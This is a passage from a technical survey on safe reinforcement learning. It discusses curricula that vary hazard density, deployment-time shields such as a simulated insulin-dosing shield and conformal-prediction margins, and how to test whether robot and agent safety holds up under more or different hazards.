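The gains in the two walking tasks probably had little to do with learning about hazards. At level 1, even PPO stayed under the cost limit of 25, so the constraint did not restrict the agent. In Walker Pathway, PPO's final cost was also under the limit at level 2. The early stages therefore mostly taught the robot to walk. When PPOLag trained directly at level 3 of this task, its cost was only 14.8, and it earned less than a quarter of the reward it earned at level 1. An agent that could already walk would have had less trouble using the remaining room under the limit.

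Safety transfer helped only in Walker Pathway, where the unconstrained policy's cost of 37 was already fairly close to the limit. In Reacher Reach, PPO's cost was more than four times the limit, and most algorithms failed to bring it down far enough in the remaining steps. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that a nearly safe policy is easier to correct than a very unsafe one, and that teaching the task first and adding safety later does not always work.

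### A teacher that steps in before an accident

An agent in a staged curriculum still has accidents while it learns. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, designed a curriculum that leaves the hazards alone and changes how much help the agent gets, much as a parent might fit training wheels to a bicycle and later remove them. The procedure runs as follows:

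1. The designer gives an automatic teacher several kinds of intervention. Each has a set of trigger states and a rule for moving the student from them to a safe state.
2. The student trains under one intervention. Being rescued doesn't reduce its reward, but a separate constraint limits how often it may need rescuing.
3. When the student's reward and its rate of rescues pass certain thresholds, the teacher switches to another intervention.
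4. After training, the teacher scores the student without help. It then adjusts the order of interventions and the thresholds, and tries again with a new student.

Suppose the designer will accept an expected κ unsafe events per episode after training. During training, let $\kappa_i$ be the limit on unsafe events under intervention *i* and $\tau_i$ the limit on rescues. If

$$\tau_i+\kappa_i\le\kappa$$

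then any policy that respects both limits is also safe enough without the teacher. This holds because an unassisted student can fail only in a place where the teacher used to rescue it or in one where the teacher couldn't prevent the failure.

The kind of intervention matters a good deal. In a grid world with a frozen lake, one intervention put the student back where it had been a step earlier. Students trained this way learned quickly but then stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes in a way the real lake didn't allow. Another intervention sent students back to the start, and they never explored far enough to reach the goal. The best curriculum used the one-step reset first and the return to the start later.

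Turchetta and colleagues also trained students to land a simulated spacecraft. The students couldn't sense their distance from the ground. Two interventions, called Narrow and Wide, caught them when they left a funnel-shaped region above the landing pad.

| Training | Failures during training | Failures afterwards, without help | Successes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 1,228.8 | 7.9% | 90.1% |
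| Narrow only | 1.0 | 30.0% | 72.4% |
| Wide only | 3.4 | 17.6% | 81.4% |
| Narrow, then Wide | 1.6 | 10.5% | 88.4% |

Students that trained only with the Narrow intervention had the fewest accidents in training and by far the most afterwards. They had hardly seen the situations the teacher kept them out of. This is the clearest case here of safety that depended on the training conditions.

The optimized curriculum removed nearly all the training accidents but did not make the final policy any safer than ordinary training did. After training, its students failed slightly more often than ordinarily trained ones (10.5% against 7.9%). They failed less often with noisy sensors (10.5% against 11.8%) and slightly more often with a smaller network (6.6% against 6.1%). Avoiding more than a thousand crashes would matter a great deal if a real spacecraft had to do the learning, but not in simulation,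 where crashes do no damage.

### Choosing practice tasks by their cost

An algorithm can choose tasks the agent can do safely instead of intervening. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues argue in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that most automatic curricula choose tasks badly because they consider only reward.

In the paper's example, an agent starts at the bottom left of a maze and has to reach goals along the top, with a hazardous region in between. CURROT, an existing method, gradually moves the practice goals towards the top along the most direct route, so many of them land in the hazardous region. The agent can then learn to cross the region, or stay out and fail to reach those goals.

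Their own method, safe curriculum generation (SCG), has three phases:

1. *Low cost.* SCG draws a batch of tasks, trains the agent on them and records the results. It draws the next tasks from around those with a below-average cost, until the median cost falls below a threshold.
2. *High reward.* It then favours tasks with above-average reward, until the median reward also passes a threshold.
3. *Approach to the target.* It moves the tasks towards the ones the agent will finally have to do, but only through tasks whose estimated reward is high enough and whose estimated cost is low enough.

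In the maze, this led the practice goals up the right-hand side, around the hazards.

Koprulu and colleagues measure safety during training by constraint violation regret,

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\max\bigl(0,\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\varrho_l}[V_c^{\pi_l}(x)]-D\bigr)$$

where $\varrho_l$ is the distribution of tasks *x* at training episode *l*, $V_c^{\pi_l}(x)$ the expected discounted cost of the current policy on task *x*, and *D* the limit, which they set to zero. An agent can't make up for early violations by being especially safe later, because only the excess over the limit counts.

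They tested SCG in the maze and in two robot tasks based on Safety-Gymnasium, one of which involved pushing a box. It was the only method whose final policies had zero cost and the highest success rate in all three. It also had the lowest regret among the methods that managed this in any one environment. In the maze, training directly on the target tasks led to fewer violations than SCG, but the agent didn't reliably learn to reach the goals.

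The early phases of SCG can affect the final policy. When training skipped the low-cost phase, the median final cost in the box-pushing task was still zero, but several training runs produced unsafe policies. An agent that learns to get rewards in dangerous places may therefore keep some of that habit even after practising the target tasks.

The number and positions of the hazards stayed fixed in these experiments. The curriculum changed only the goal's position and how close the agent had to get to it. When Koprulu and colleagues checked individual target goals, the policies were safe and successful at all of them except some just above the hazardous area in one task. These results show that the order of training matters for familiar hazards, but they don't show whether SCG would help with more hazards.

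### Searching for scenes the agent handles badly

A generator can also target the agent's weaknesses. Dennis and colleagues proposed unsupervised environment design in 2020, along with a method called PAIRED. In PAIRED, as Koprulu and colleagues describe it, an adversary creates the training environments but avoids impossible ones. Without that restriction, the adversary could make the agent fail by walling in its goal, which would teach the agent nothing. A related method, prioritized level replay, returns to levels where the agent still seems to have much to learn. It was among the weaker methods in the SCG experiments. Because it ignores cost, it can favour a level where the agent earns its reward by crossing a hazard.

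Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, combine a generator with a statistical bound on the risk of a violation. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The agent trains with ordinary PPO for 100,000 episodes.
2. The researchers run the policy 1,000 times and label each run safe or unsafe.
3. A neural network compresses images of the visited states into a few numbers. In this compressed space, the algorithm fits a strict boundary and a looser one around the states that seem safe.
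4. It generates states between the two boundaries, where safety is in doubt, and finds starting points that tend to lead to them.
5. The agent trains from those starting points for another 100,000 episodes, and the researchers calculate the bounds again.

If *k* of *N* runs break the constraint and the boundary has *p* adjustable parameters, the smallest violation probability that the data can certify is

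$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{N}\left(k+p-1+\sqrt{2\,(k+p-1)\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\right)$$

where δ is the accepted chance that the statement is wrong. With 50 violations in 1,000 runs, 11 parameters and δ = 0.001, ε is about 0.089. An observed rate of 5% then supports a guarantee of about 9%. Prashant and Easwaran use this rule to calculate a lower and an upper bound on the risk.

| Training | Four-legged walker | Pole balanced on a cart |
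|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 episodes | 11–41% | 21–48% |
| Then ordinary PPO | 20–45% | 21–43% |
| Then curriculum adversarial training | 9–24% | 10–19% |
| Then generated scenarios | 9–18% | 10–15% |

Training on the generated scenarios gave the lowest upper bound on the share of unsafe runs in both tasks, while additional ordinary training hardly changed the range for the pole. With an upper bound of 18%, almost one run in five could still be unsafe.

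The guarantee holds only if runs after deployment come from the same distribution as the sampled runs. If the hazards become denser, the distribution changes and the bound no longer applies. The new scenarios also lie close to states the agent has already visited, so they can fill gaps in its experience but are unlikely to include a kind of hazard it has never met.

### Randomizing density instead

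A much simpler alternative is to draw the number of hazards at random in every episode. This needs no stages, thresholds or teacher, and the agent practises every density until the end of training. But many early episodes are too hard to learn from, and many later ones are too easy. Zhang and colleagues trained their crowd robot with a random number of pedestrians, and it still did fairly well slightly beyond its training range. They did not train a version in order of increasing density for comparison.

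*SEA-Nav* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes better use of varied scenes by giving a robot more practice at the difficult parts. The four-legged robot trains in 10 m by 10 m rooms full of obstacles in varied arrangements. If it went back to the start after every collision, it would spend most of its time in the easy parts of the room, so the method often restarts it about two seconds before the collision instead. Early in training, only about 10% of collisions end the episode, which leaves the robot free to explore. This rises to 50% as the robot gets better at reaching goals, and it then practises avoidance more.

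In new rooms at the hardest of three occupancy levels, the robot reached its goal in 83% of trials without these restarts and 90% with them. Collisions fell from 8% to 5%. Timeouts also fell, from 9% to 5%, so the robot did not avoid collisions by standing still. At the easiest level, both versions always reached the goal. In 40 trials with a real robot, the full system reached its goal 39 times and touched something in 5 trials.

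Both versions trained for the same number of steps, so the comparison is a fair test of the restarts. The result shows that concentrating on near-collisions can help in varied scenes, even when the scenes aren't ordered by difficulty. But Chen and colleagues don't say whether the hardest test rooms were denser than the training rooms, so it's unclear how far the skill extends.

With a cost budget, randomization also has the averaging problem described earlier, in which episodes under the budget offset episodes over it. A designer can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each hazard density.

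### Testing beyond the last stage

A master's thesis by Wilson (2026), *Analysis and Improvement of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, tests a simulated robot on conditions outside its curriculum. The robot trained in six stages of increasing complexity. Wilson then varied the number of fixed obstacles, the number, speed and movement pattern of moving ones, and the size of the arena. The robot coped reasonably well with unseen environments, but its performance declined in the more difficult ones. These tests help show the limits of one policy, but crediting the curriculum with the robot's success would require a comparison with a robot trained for just as long in another way.

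An experiment with four groups of agents, or arms, could make that comparison. Suppose each arm trains for 300 million steps in an arena of the same size:

- *Sparse only:* always 10 hazards.
- *Dense only:* always 30 hazards.
- *Curriculum:* 100 million steps each with 10, 20 and 30 hazards, in that order.
- *Randomized:* 10, 20 or 30 hazards in each episode, with equal probability.

The curriculum and randomized agents would see each density equally often, so they would differ mainly in the order of training. Agents in all four arms would then face 45 and 60 hazards without further training. Separate tests could use new arrangements, such as a wall with one gap, and new types of hazard.

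The cost budget could produce differences unrelated to what the agents learned about hazards in general. The table extends the earlier budget example to all four arms. The limit is again 25, every agent uses it up, and the curriculum agent is assumed to adapt fully to its last stage.

| Training | Cost per hazard | Total cost with 10 hazards | With 30 | With 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse only | 2.5 | 25 | 75 | 150 |
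| Dense only | 0.83 | 8.3 | 25 | 50 |
| Curriculum | 0.83 | 8.3 | 25 | 50 |
| Randomized | 1.25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 75 |

On these assumptions, the curriculum agent would be as safe as the dense-only agent at every density. It would look much better than the sparse-only agent only because its last stage had a stricter limit per hazard. The randomized agent would look worse because of the averaging problem. A fairer experiment would give every agent the same limit per hazard, say 0.83. If the curriculum agent still had fewer violations among 60 hazards, that would be evidence that it had learned more general caution from the order of training.

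The same experiment could measure forgetting. An agent that has spent its last 100 million steps among 30 hazards may no longer behave well around 10, or may have lost a skill that only an early stage required. HASARD and CRAX scored their curriculum agents at level 3, so their results don't show whether the agents got worse at earlier levels. Researchers could save the agent after each stage and later compare the saved versions with the final one on the early levels. The randomized agent should forget less, since it keeps practising with few hazards throughout training.

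An agent may end up too cautious if the designer changes stages at the wrong time. Tomilin and colleagues published heat maps of an agent's movement during level 1 of Remedy Rush. The agent moved at random at first, then greedily, then very little, and only later found a policy that was both safe and productive. If the designer raises the difficulty while the agent is barely moving, it may get too little reward to learn that later policy. The four-arm test should therefore count timeouts separately from violations.

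## Checks that run while the agent acts

A policy is fixed once training ends, and it may not suit the conditions the agent then meets. A shield is a separate check that runs at deployment. It predicts the results of the policy's proposed actions and blocks or replaces the ones that look unsafe. Safety then depends largely on the shield's predictions, which also have to be accurate in the new conditions.

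### How a shield works

Most shields repeat four steps each time the agent acts:

1. The policy proposes one or more actions.
2. A model predicts the consequences of each, anywhere from one time step to a few hours ahead.
3. The shield blocks actions whose predicted consequences cross a safety threshold, or makes them less likely.
4. The agent takes one of the remaining actions. If none remain, a fallback takes over, for example by braking or choosing the least dangerous action.

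Suppose a robot has to stay 30 cm from a pillar, and its model can be wrong by up to 10 cm. The shield requires a predicted clearance of 40 cm. If the policy proposes paths with predicted clearances of 60, 45 and 35 cm, the shield blocks the last one, although it would probably have been safe. A less accurate model needs a wider margin and so blocks more harmless actions.

The blocker that Kenton and colleagues tested around lava was a simple shield that classified actions directly, without predicting where they led.

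### Eight algorithms and nine new patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the safety generalization gap and how much of it a shield could close. Their agents recommended insulin doses and meals to keep the blood glucose of simulated people with diabetes between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Low glucose is a more urgent danger than high glucose. Insulin acts slowly, so several reasonable-looking doses can add up to a dangerous low later.

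The dangerous glucose levels are the same for every patient, but patients respond differently to insulin and food, in ways the agent can't observe directly. The study therefore tests a change in dynamics and doesn't show what happens when there are more hazards.

The simulator covered children, adolescents and adults, and three conditions: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. For each of the nine combinations of age group and condition, every algorithm trained on one patient in one-day episodes. Its policy then treated the other nine patients in that group for seven simulated days each, with no further training. The table shows the percentage of time in the healthy range and a risk index, where higher is worse.

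| Algorithm | In range, training patient | In range, new patients | Change in points | Risk, training patient | Risk, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | −10.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3 | 75.2 | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
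| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8 | 74.4 | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The safety targets were more than 80% of the time in the healthy range and a risk index below 5. Seven algorithms met both targets on their training patients, and none met either target on new ones. With those seven, new patients spent two or three more hours a day outside the healthy range than the training patients did.

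PCPO, which corrects each policy update by projecting it back towards the constraint, is the exception because it never learned to control glucose. It had the smallest gap but by far the worst results, so a small gap is a good sign only if the policy was safe in training.

Training on one patient is a severe test, much like training on the single map in the lava world of Leike and colleagues. The drop on new patients might be smaller for a policy trained on many. Some new patients may also be harder to treat than the training patient, which would increase the drop even for a policy that generalizes well.

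### What the diabetes shield does

The shield's response depends on the current glucose level:

- *Below 60 mg/dL*, it gives rescue carbohydrates and blocks all insulin.
- *From 60 to 80 mg/dL*, it leaves the policy alone. Small errors in this zone had led it to recommend unnecessary carbohydrates again and again.
- *At 80 mg/dL or above*, it takes the policy's most probable insulin doses, pairs each with every meal size, and predicts glucose for each combination. It penalizes a combination if the prediction falls below 80 or rises above a limit set somewhat under 180.

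The penalties change the policy's probabilities according to

$$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid s)\,e^{M(s,a)}$$

where *M* is negative for a penalized action. With *M* = −3, for example, the action becomes about a twentieth as likely relative to the others. It can still happen.

The predictions come from a model that combines several learned patterns of glucose change and fits their weights to the patient's own data, so it can adapt to a new patient without any change to the policy. Its average error on two-hour forecasts was about 2.8 mg/dL, compared with 3.2 and 4.1 for two simpler models.

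Kwon and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let $\hat G_\tau$ be the predicted glucose at time τ and $G_\tau$ the true value. The theorem assumes that, for any action,

$$\Pr\left(\max_{\tau}\bigl(\hat G_\tau-G_\tau\bigr)\le\varepsilon\right)\ge 1-\alpha$$

This means the model rarely overestimates glucose by more than ε at any point in the forecast. An action passes the shield's check only if predicted glucose stays at 80 or more, which is ε = 10 above the clinical limit of 70. If the model overestimates by at most 10, the true glucose then stays at 70 or more. An action that passes the check therefore avoids low glucose over the forecast period with probability at least 1 − α.

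The proof is little more than a subtraction, so the guarantee depends on whether the assumption about prediction error holds for the new patient. That assumption concerns the largest overestimate in a forecast, so the average error of 2.8 is encouraging but doesn't show that the assumption holds. The guarantee also doesn't cover penalized actions that the agent takes anyway, or the zone from 60 to 80, where the predictive check is off.

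### How much the shield recovered

The next table shows the effect of adding the shield. Each cell gives the change in time in range, then the change in glucose variability (the standard deviation divided by the mean), both in percentage points. Lower variability is better.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 / −2.6 | +13.5 / −6.7 | +5.2 / −2.8 |
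| CUP | −0.2 / −0.7 | +4.2 / +0.5 | +3.7 / −3.9 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 / −4.3 | +3.5 / −0.4 | +5.4 / −1.5 |
| CRPO | +7.8 / −1.2 | +8.0 / 0.0 | +11.8 / −7.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 / −3.2 | +14.2 / −5.5 | +4.5 / +4.4 |
| RCPO | +6.9 / −3.9 | +12.7 / −0.8 | +0.9 / +5.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 / −0.4 | +4.1 / −0.8 | +0.7 / +5.5 |
| PCPO | −0.1 / −3.6 | +2.0 / −0.1 | +2.9 / −0.5 |

Time in range rose in 22 of the 24 cases. The average gain was 4.5 percentage points for type 1, 7.8 for type 2 with a pump and 4.4 for type 2 without one. Averaged over the three conditions, time in range was 84% to 87% with shielded CPO, CRPO, PPO-Lagrangian and RCPO, about the same as on their training patients. With shielded CUP and FOCOPS it was only about 80%, down from 88% or more on their training patients. This comparison is rough, because the unshielded scores in the two sets of results differ by up to three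 points.

Without a pump, the shield increased glucose variability for three algorithms. Large swings contribute to complications even when time in range is the same. For RCPO, time in range rose by less than a point and the risk index barely changed, so the shield may have done more harm than good.

The shield also did little for PCPO, because it can only reweight actions that the policy proposes. A simpler shield with fixed rules sometimes worked better for weak policies like this one. With most other policies, the fixed rules often made glucose control worse than having no shield. A large dose to correct high glucose would overshoot, the resulting low would trigger a meal, and glucose would rise again.

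### Setting the margin from past errors

The diabetes shield used a fixed margin of 10 mg/dL. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the margin from the model's past errors instead. Suppose a model has made 99 predictions of where a pedestrian will be. Sort the 99 errors by size and use the 95th smallest as the margin. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, it will fall within the margin with probability 95%. In general, for *t* past errors and an accepted failure rate δ, the margin is the *q*-th smallest error, with

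$$q=\lceil (t+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

This works for any model, since a poor one gets a wide margin. But the new error has to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning their order carries no information. If the past errors come from people walking and the next person is running, the new error will probably be larger, and the 95% guarantee no longer holds. An agent's experience breaks the assumption even without such a change, because each situation depends on the one before.

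Adaptive versions keep adjusting the margin *m* as new errors arrive:

$$m\leftarrow m+\gamma\,(\text{miss}-\alpha)$$

Here "miss" is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate of misses, and γ sets how fast the margin adjusts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 10 cm, a miss widens the margin by 9 cm, and each prediction that doesn't miss narrows it by 1 cm. These changes balance when one prediction in ten misses. But the margin widens only after a miss, which may already have caused a collision.

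The number of hazards also matters if each hazard has its own margin. With a 5% failure rate for each person and independent errors, the chance that at least one of 5 people is outside their margin is 23%. With 20 people, it is 64%.

### Overriding the policy or warning it

In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) use adaptive margins to override a robot's policy. Gravity, friction and other physical properties change between episodes, and the robot can't observe them. The robot's prediction model is a weighted sum of learned functions. The weights come from the episode so far, so the model adapts without retraining.

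When the robot is close to a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts the next step or two for each. It subtracts two error margins from the predicted clearance, one for the robot's position and one for the hazard's. It then picks at random among the best actions that pass, or takes the one with the highest score if none pass. The shield works without the conformal margin for the first 100 steps of each episode, while it is still collecting errors.

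If the margins hold with probability 1 − δ, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta)$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is how often no action passes. The experiments set δ to 2%. Even if a safe action always exists, the bound allows 20 unsafe steps in 1,000, close to the usual budget of 25. If no action passes 10% of the time, the bound rises to 11.8%. More hazards would presumably make this more common, and the theorem gives no way to predict by how much.

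The out-of-distribution test scaled the physical properties beyond their training range and also added obstacles. The full method, which also trains the policy to avoid actions with high predicted future cost, earned high reward with few violations in all four tasks, for both a point robot and a car. Although the competing algorithms all received the true physical properties, CPO and Sauté earned less reward while also keeping violations low, and the others gave inconsistent results. Because the physics and the number of obstacles changed together, the test doesn't show how well the shield handles extra obstacles alone.

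The benefit was less consistent under training conditions. When the shield sampled ten actions at a time, the full method had a lower violation rate than the base algorithm in only four of eight robot-task combinations. With fifty actions, its rate was lower in seven.

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the margins to the policy instead. The robot crosses a 12 m by 12 m area with 20 pedestrians. A model predicts each person's path, and an adaptive method estimates the error at each future step. The policy takes these estimates as inputs. Training also penalizes it for entering the areas people are predicted to occupy, which grow with the estimated error. At deployment nothing blocks the policy's actions, but the margins keep updating, so the robot can give unpredictable people more room.

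The table shows the percentage of test episodes that ended in a collision.

| Crowd | No margins | Margins as input only | Margins as input and in the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 7.3 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| One person in five moves at up to 2 m/s | 25.8 | 23.0 | 12.8 |
| People follow a different movement model | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| People walk in tight groups | 28.9 | 16.9 | 5.7 |

Giving the policy the predictions' uncertainty as an input helped only a little when some people rushed. Adding the cost helped much more, but showing how much of this gain came from adapting the margin would require a comparison with a fixed margin in the cost. In the familiar crowd, the robot's paths were 25% longer and took 36% more time than without margins. When some people rushed, its collision rate still more than quadrupled. These tests changed how people moved and grouped but kept the crowd at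 20 people.

A simple predictor that assumed people would keep walking at their current velocity did about as well as a learned one. This suggests that Yao and colleagues' robot benefited more from estimates of how wrong its predictions might be than from more accurate predictions.

### Comparing actions with the remaining budget

A shield can also enforce a cost budget. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds such a shield to the agent of Moeini and colleagues, which finds hidden obstacles by hitting them. Several networks estimate the total future cost of each candidate action, and the shield uses the highest estimate. If this estimate exceeds the remaining budget by *x*, the shield multiplies the action's weight by $e^{-x}$. With a budget of 3 left, an action with a predicted cost of 5 keeps about 14% of its weight,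 while one with a predicted cost of 2 is unaffected.

Three of the five tests moved obstacles and goals from the centre to the edges. In the grid version, the shield raised average reward from 0.62 to 0.90 and lowered cost from 1.66 to 0.87. With the shield, the simulated point robot and car had more collisions at first, but the point robot had fewer from the third episode and the car from the second. After that, the point robot's cost was 25% lower and the car's was 20% lower. This is decent evidence that a shield can help with new layouts, even when the agent can't see the obstacles.

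The other two tests gave walking robots new target speeds. On one robot, HalfCheetah, cost fell by 81% but reward also fell by 39%. The shield's model made its largest prediction errors on this robot, which may have made the shield too cautious. The accompanying theorem limits how much the spare budget can shrink in one step, given the size of the prediction errors. It doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within budget, because the shield can still allow an action that it predicts will exceed the budget.

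### What a shield cannot fix

A shield can't protect against a hazard its model leaves out. If a robot's sensors don't register acid on the floor, the predicted clearance stays ample as the robot drives into it. The diabetes shield has the same weakness when the patient doesn't announce a meal. Latent-space safety filters, which run their checks on a learned representation, may miss anything the representation omits, as Trinh and colleagues found with their coin detector. A shield also can't block an unmarked harm, because none of its thresholds cover it.

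A shield can also act too late. In an inevitable collision state, every action leads to a collision, and the fallback can at best reduce the damage. The drone described earlier needs two seconds to stop from 10 m/s, so a shield that checks only a step or two ahead could allow every action until a crash is unavoidable.

One solution is to check that the agent could still return to safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives the agent a simple backup controller and a region where that controller can keep it safe indefinitely. A shield allows an action only if, with high probability, the backup controller could then return the agent to this region without a violation. The shielded agents had some violations while the model of the dynamics was still inaccurate, but by the end of training they had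 none in any of ten simulated tasks.

The guarantee weakens over long episodes because small risks add up. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per step allows a 10% chance of a violation over 1,000 steps.

Goodall and Belardinelli's results also include an extreme case of overblocking. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is supposed to hop forwards, but the shield overrode its policy at every step. The robot never fell, and it earned exactly the 1,000 points available for staying upright through 1,000 steps, so it apparently went nowhere. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this kind of result to the quality of the backup controller and the small region where it is known to work.

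Denser hazards make overblocking more likely, because the gaps between them may be too narrow for the margin, as with Tan and colleagues' drones. Adaptive margins grow when predictions get worse, which may well happen in an unfamiliar crowd, where the gaps are already narrow. The robot may then freeze for much the same reason as the planners Trautman and Krause described.

### Training with the filter switched on

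In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that blocking actions during training doesn't have to make the final policy worse at its task, though researchers often assume it does. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest set of states where it can stay safe forever.

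Such a filter never alters a safe action, so every safe policy remains available during training and earns the same reward as it would without the filter. The filter also makes the agent's executed actions safe, whatever policy the agent learns. The best policy in the filtered environment therefore earns as much reward as the best policy that never causes a failure.

The result requires every episode to start in a safe state, the dynamics and rewards to stay the same, and the training algorithm to converge. The same filter also has to run at deployment, which matters because a policy trained behind one may never have learned to avoid danger by itself. Goodall and Belardinelli's policies were still unsafe without the shield at the end of training, much like the student agents that Turchetta and colleagues trained with only the Narrow intervention.

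Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters with a simulated car. One simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a safe stop. It had no violations in five training runs on either of two tasks. The other filter used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or ordinary SAC did. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as policies trained with those two algorithms.

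The walls and the four pillars stayed in the same places throughout these tests. If an operator adds pillars, the set of safe states shrinks and the old filter is no longer perfect, so someone has to compute a new one. A correct new filter would make the agent safe again, but the agent learned its policy among four pillars, so that policy might no longer be a good way to reach the goal.

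## How to test whether safety survives a change of hazards

Many of the experiments described so far changed several things at once, scored each agent only in the conditions it had trained in, or used too few runs to detect a modest difference. The four-arm experiment would compare sparse, dense, staged and randomized training. Any such test also needs a plan for which hazards to change, what to compare the policy with, and how many runs to collect.

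### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a delivery robot has trained in a 20 m by 20 m hall among 10 round carts, each with a radius of 0.3 m and a top speed of 0.5 m/s. A tester could run the trained policy under five separate changes to this setup, keeping everything else as it was in training.

| What changes | Test values | What else may change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 20, 40 and 80 carts | Gaps become narrower |
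| Layout | Clusters, or a row with one gap | The route to the goal becomes longer or shorter |
| Size | Radius of 0.45 m and 0.6 m | Gaps become narrower |
| Speed | Up to 1 m/s and 2 m/s | The robot meets more carts per minute |
| Type | Carts of a new shape, then a hole in the floor | The hole has a new look and a new effect |

The last column shows that even a single change has side effects. With 40 carts, the robot meets more of them and has less room between them. The tester can separate these effects by running one version that scatters the carts freely and another that keeps them at least 2 m apart. If the robot is safe only in the second version, narrow gaps are probably the problem.

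Simulator settings can also differ between training and testing. Azad and colleagues set their drone's collision radius to 0.3 m in training but 0.25 m in the tests, which made the tests slightly easier for every policy.

The next step is to combine changes, because two that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. In Karaman and Frazzoli's forest, for example, a fast bird has a safe path if a quantity proportional to both tree density and speed is below about 0.07. If the quantity starts at 0.03, doubling either density or speed raises it to 0.06, and a safe path still exists. Doubling both raises it to 0.12, and a safe path is no longer guaranteed. Testing every combination of five factors with four values each would take 1,024 tests, but testing each pair of factors together, with one raised value per factor, takes only ten.

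### Comparing with a policy trained on the hard version

A robot that hits more carts among 80 than among 10 may have failed to transfer what it learned, or 80 carts may simply be harder to avoid. To find out, the tester needs a second policy that trained among 80 carts. If $\pi_{10}$ and $\pi_{80}$ are the two policies and $J(\pi;n)$ is the collision rate of policy π among *n* carts, the safety generalization gap splits into two parts:

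$$J(\pi_{10};80)-J(\pi_{10};10)=\underbrace{J(\pi_{10};80)-J(\pi_{80};80)}_{\text{failure to transfer}}+\underbrace{J(\pi_{80};80)-J(\pi_{10};10)}_{\text{difficulty}}$$

The table shows invented results for these two policies.

| Carts | Trained on 10: collided | Trained on 10: stalled | Trained on 80: collided | Trained on 80: stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| 20 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
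| 40 | 5% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| 80 | 14% | 16% | 9% | 8% |

Here the sparse-trained policy's collision rate rises by 13 points, eight due to difficulty and five to a failure to transfer. Stalling also rises, and the collision rates should be read with that in mind, because a robot that stops early in a run has fewer chances to hit something. If the robot can hit a cart and still reach its goal, the tester should report safe successes separately from all successes.

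The comparison works only if the second policy is good. PPOCost, for example, froze when Tomilin and colleagues trained it directly on the harder levels of Remedy Rush. In such cases, a better standard would be an agent trained with a curriculum, or a planner that knows where every cart is. Both policies also need the same cost limit per hazard, as in the four-arm experiment.

A graph of these results would have the number of carts on the horizontal axis and a line for each outcome. A single average is much less useful. The sparse-trained policy averages a 5.5% collision rate, which is more than twice its rate among 20 carts and well under half its rate among 80. An operator with a particular site in mind can instead weight the results by how often each density occurs there. If the hall has 10 carts 90% of the time and 80 carts the rest of the time, the expected collision rate is 2.3%. If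 those proportions are reversed, it is 12.7%.

Changes in layout or hazard type have no natural unit of distance, so they need separate graphs or a plain list of conditions. Combining all the changes into one "distance from training" would require deciding, for example, how many extra carts are equivalent to a hole in the floor.

### Using the same scenes for every policy

Some random scenes are harder than others, so one policy may look safer only because it got easier scenes. Testing every policy in the same scenes removes this source of error. Azad and colleagues did this by giving both of their policies the same random seeds.

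Testing both policies on the same scenes also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose policy A collides in 20 of 128 scenes and policy B in 12. If the policies were equally safe and faced different scenes, a difference this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Now suppose they faced the same scenes, and B collided only in scenes where A also collided. B then did better in eight scenes and worse in none. If the policies were equally safe, a split this one-sided, in either direction, would arise by chance only 0.8% of the time (2/256).

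### From one hazard to five hundred

With an independent probability *p* of failing at each of *n* hazards, a robot's chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the robot's chance of failing at each hazard is *p* = 0.1%, its chance of failing at least once is 1% for 10 hazards and 39% for 500. To keep that chance at 1% with 500 hazards, the robot could fail at only about one hazard in 50,000. A policy that looks almost perfect in tests with few hazards can therefore be unacceptable for a long job in a crowded place.

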